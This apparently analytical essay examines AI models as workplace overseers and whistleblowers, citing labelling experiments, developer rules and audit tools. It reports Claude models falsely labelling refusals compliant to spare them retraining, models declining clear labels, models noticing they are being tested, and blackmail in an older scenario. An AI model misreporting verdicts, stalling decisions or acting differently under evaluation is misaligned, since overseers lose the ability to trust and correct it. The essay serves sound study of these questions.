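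A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%, or lower. Models from other developers made far fewer errors even with the looser definition, although the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on judgements about people. If the effect carries over, an overseer told that a "violation" means dismissal might quietly mark the slow pharmacist as compliant. She would benefit, but her employer could no longer tell which of the overseer's records were true.

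### Developers' rules on reporting people

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Lynch and colleagues quote a rule from the Spec that forbids models from pursuing extra goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing as an example. If a user asks for help with a crime, the model should refuse and take no further action. OpenAI explains that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

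OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The rule against enforcing morality is therefore probably unchanged in substance, but the wording quoted above predates the revision.

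Under Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's equivalent, the model should raise concerns or decline to continue instead of taking drastic action on its own. It should also be like "a conscientious objector" towards illegitimate uses of power, which include hiding material risks from the public or regulators. Lynch and colleagues consider the constitution ambiguous in the case of the misleading safety result, and note that Google has published no comparable document for its Gemini models.

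These rules are mainly about models that act without permission, so they do little to protect the clerk. If her employer instructs a model to read her email and report anything suspicious, reporting her is part of its assigned task. A model that follows the rules would normally report her, though it wouldn't report her employer to a regulator.

### The same error in many institutions

Suppose ten benefit offices each wrongly accuse 5% of innocent applicants, and that their errors are independent. Someone who applies to all ten has a 40% chance of at least one false accusation, but almost no chance of ten. If the offices all give the same records to the same model, the average number of false accusations stays the same, but they all fall on the same 5% of applicants, who are accused at every office.

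A second opinion also helps less when both reviewers make the same errors. If two reviewers each wrongly accuse 5% of innocent people and err independently, both will accuse only 0.25% of them. If their errors are identical, both will accuse 5%. Buying the second model from another company may not help, since the eight models that failed to clear Chris came from six developers.

One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can fix it everywhere, whereas ten prejudiced managers would each need retraining. But someone has to notice the error first, and because each office sees only its own appeals, the offices would have to compare the cases in which they reversed the model's verdict.

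### Cheap and complete enforcement

A supervisor notices few minor breaches and ignores some of those, but a language model could read every message and record every breach. Suppose a clerk breaks a small rule once a month to help someone, and her employer dismisses people after three warnings. She will keep her job for about five years on average if her supervisor records 5% of her breaches, but for only about three months if a model records 95% of them under the same rule and penalty.

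*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that let people break a rule from "regimented" systems that don't. It argues that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write constraints covering all undesirable behaviour, so well-designed artificial agents need some ability to disobey. An AI overseer leaves disobedience possible, but if every breach brings a penalty, few people will break a rule to help a stranger. The employer may then never learn that a rule is bad, because nobody breaks it any more.

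Supervisors can use their discretion unfairly, for example by overlooking a friend's breach and reporting a rival's. Complete enforcement would remove that discretion and at least treat both people equally. An employer could also use a full record to find and rewrite the rules that its staff keep breaking to help people.

An employer could also tell the model to ignore minor breaches that help someone, but the employer would then have to write down what it will tolerate. Hospital managers may be glad that nurses share a password in an emergency and still be unwilling to put that in writing, where a regulator or a patient's lawyer could read it. A human supervisor can tolerate the practice without anyone having to approve it.

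### Losing people who can refuse or disclose

Abusive monitoring has usually needed staff to carry it out, and some of them object. For example, whistleblowers told Senate staff that the Commerce Department's security unit had ordered searches for "ethnic surnames". If a language model had run those searches, fewer people would have known about them, and no human agent would have had to decide whether to carry them out.

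Models can refuse too. In transcripts that Lynch and colleagues used in their labelling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declines to help maintain a political classification system. But the researchers selected those transcripts because they contained refusals, so the sample doesn't show how often the model refuses. An employer can also switch to a more obedient model, which is easier than replacing a department. And if a model refuses but tells no one outside, as the developers' rules intend, the public doesn't find out.

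Slavkovik and colleagues would go further and let machines report the companies that make or deploy them. A report would normally go first to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and then to a regulator, with a shortcut for urgent cases. The system would replace the reporter's identity with a pseudonym, and only designated investigators could look up the real identity. They don't count reports about users as whistleblowing, in order to avoid what they call "random snitching".

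Their safeguard against false reports can also reject true ones. It protects a report only if no highly reliable evidence contradicts it, and otherwise treats the report as an unauthorised disclosure. Suppose a model, or the engineer herself, correctly reports that someone has falsified the safety test records. If the system treats those records as reliable, they will contradict the report, because they show that the tests went well. To prevent this, the check would have to exclude any evidence that the accused could have altered.

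It is hard to keep the benefits of dissent by AI models without its errors. A model that is free to contact outsiders can expose an abusive employer, but it may also report a company for putting sugar in candy.

### Consistency, questions and audits

The case for AI overseers depends partly on how human managers compare. A manager may be tired, dislike the clerk or have only an hour to review 20 cases. In *OrgForge-IT*, each of the two best models gave the same verdicts both times it judged the same records, with the software's randomness turned off. Rewording the instructions also left verdict accuracy unchanged in the four models tested this way. But Gelman and colleagues got a different number of false alarms in every run, and a model that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong about Chris.

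Repeatability is still useful for appeals. A reviewer can change the clerk's name, remove the quarrel with her manager and run the case through the model again to see whether the verdict changes. This test doesn't work on a human judge such as a manager, who will remember the first version.

A model could also message the clerk that evening to ask what the files are for before accusing them, and it could easily do the same with hundreds of other people. None of the three detection tests allowed this, so they may understate how well an overseer could do. But as with a human investigator, asking could warn a thief or expose a whistleblower, so it suits long appointments and late logins better than suspected espionage.

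A model may also avoid a decision if it has the option. When Lynch and colleagues let the judges decline to give a label, the Claude models mostly declined, even though the correct label was clear. An employer would need to check that its overseer asks questions because facts are missing and reaches a verdict once it has them.

The best argument for AI overseers may be that employers can test them on hundreds of staged cases before use, while few managers have had to pass such a test before getting the power to discipline someone. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Spec.

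A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In a scenario about sabotaging AI research, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Lynch and colleagues also report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of detecting a test, its rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. An employer could reduce this problem by mixing staged cases into the overseer's daily work.

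The model that runs the audit can also be biased. In another experiment, the Petri auditor had to label the behaviour it had just observed, after a warning that a "non-compliant" label would lead to retraining. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. In at least one run, Opus 4.6 described the refusal accurately in its report but then labelled it compliant, so a person who read only the labels would have missed the error.
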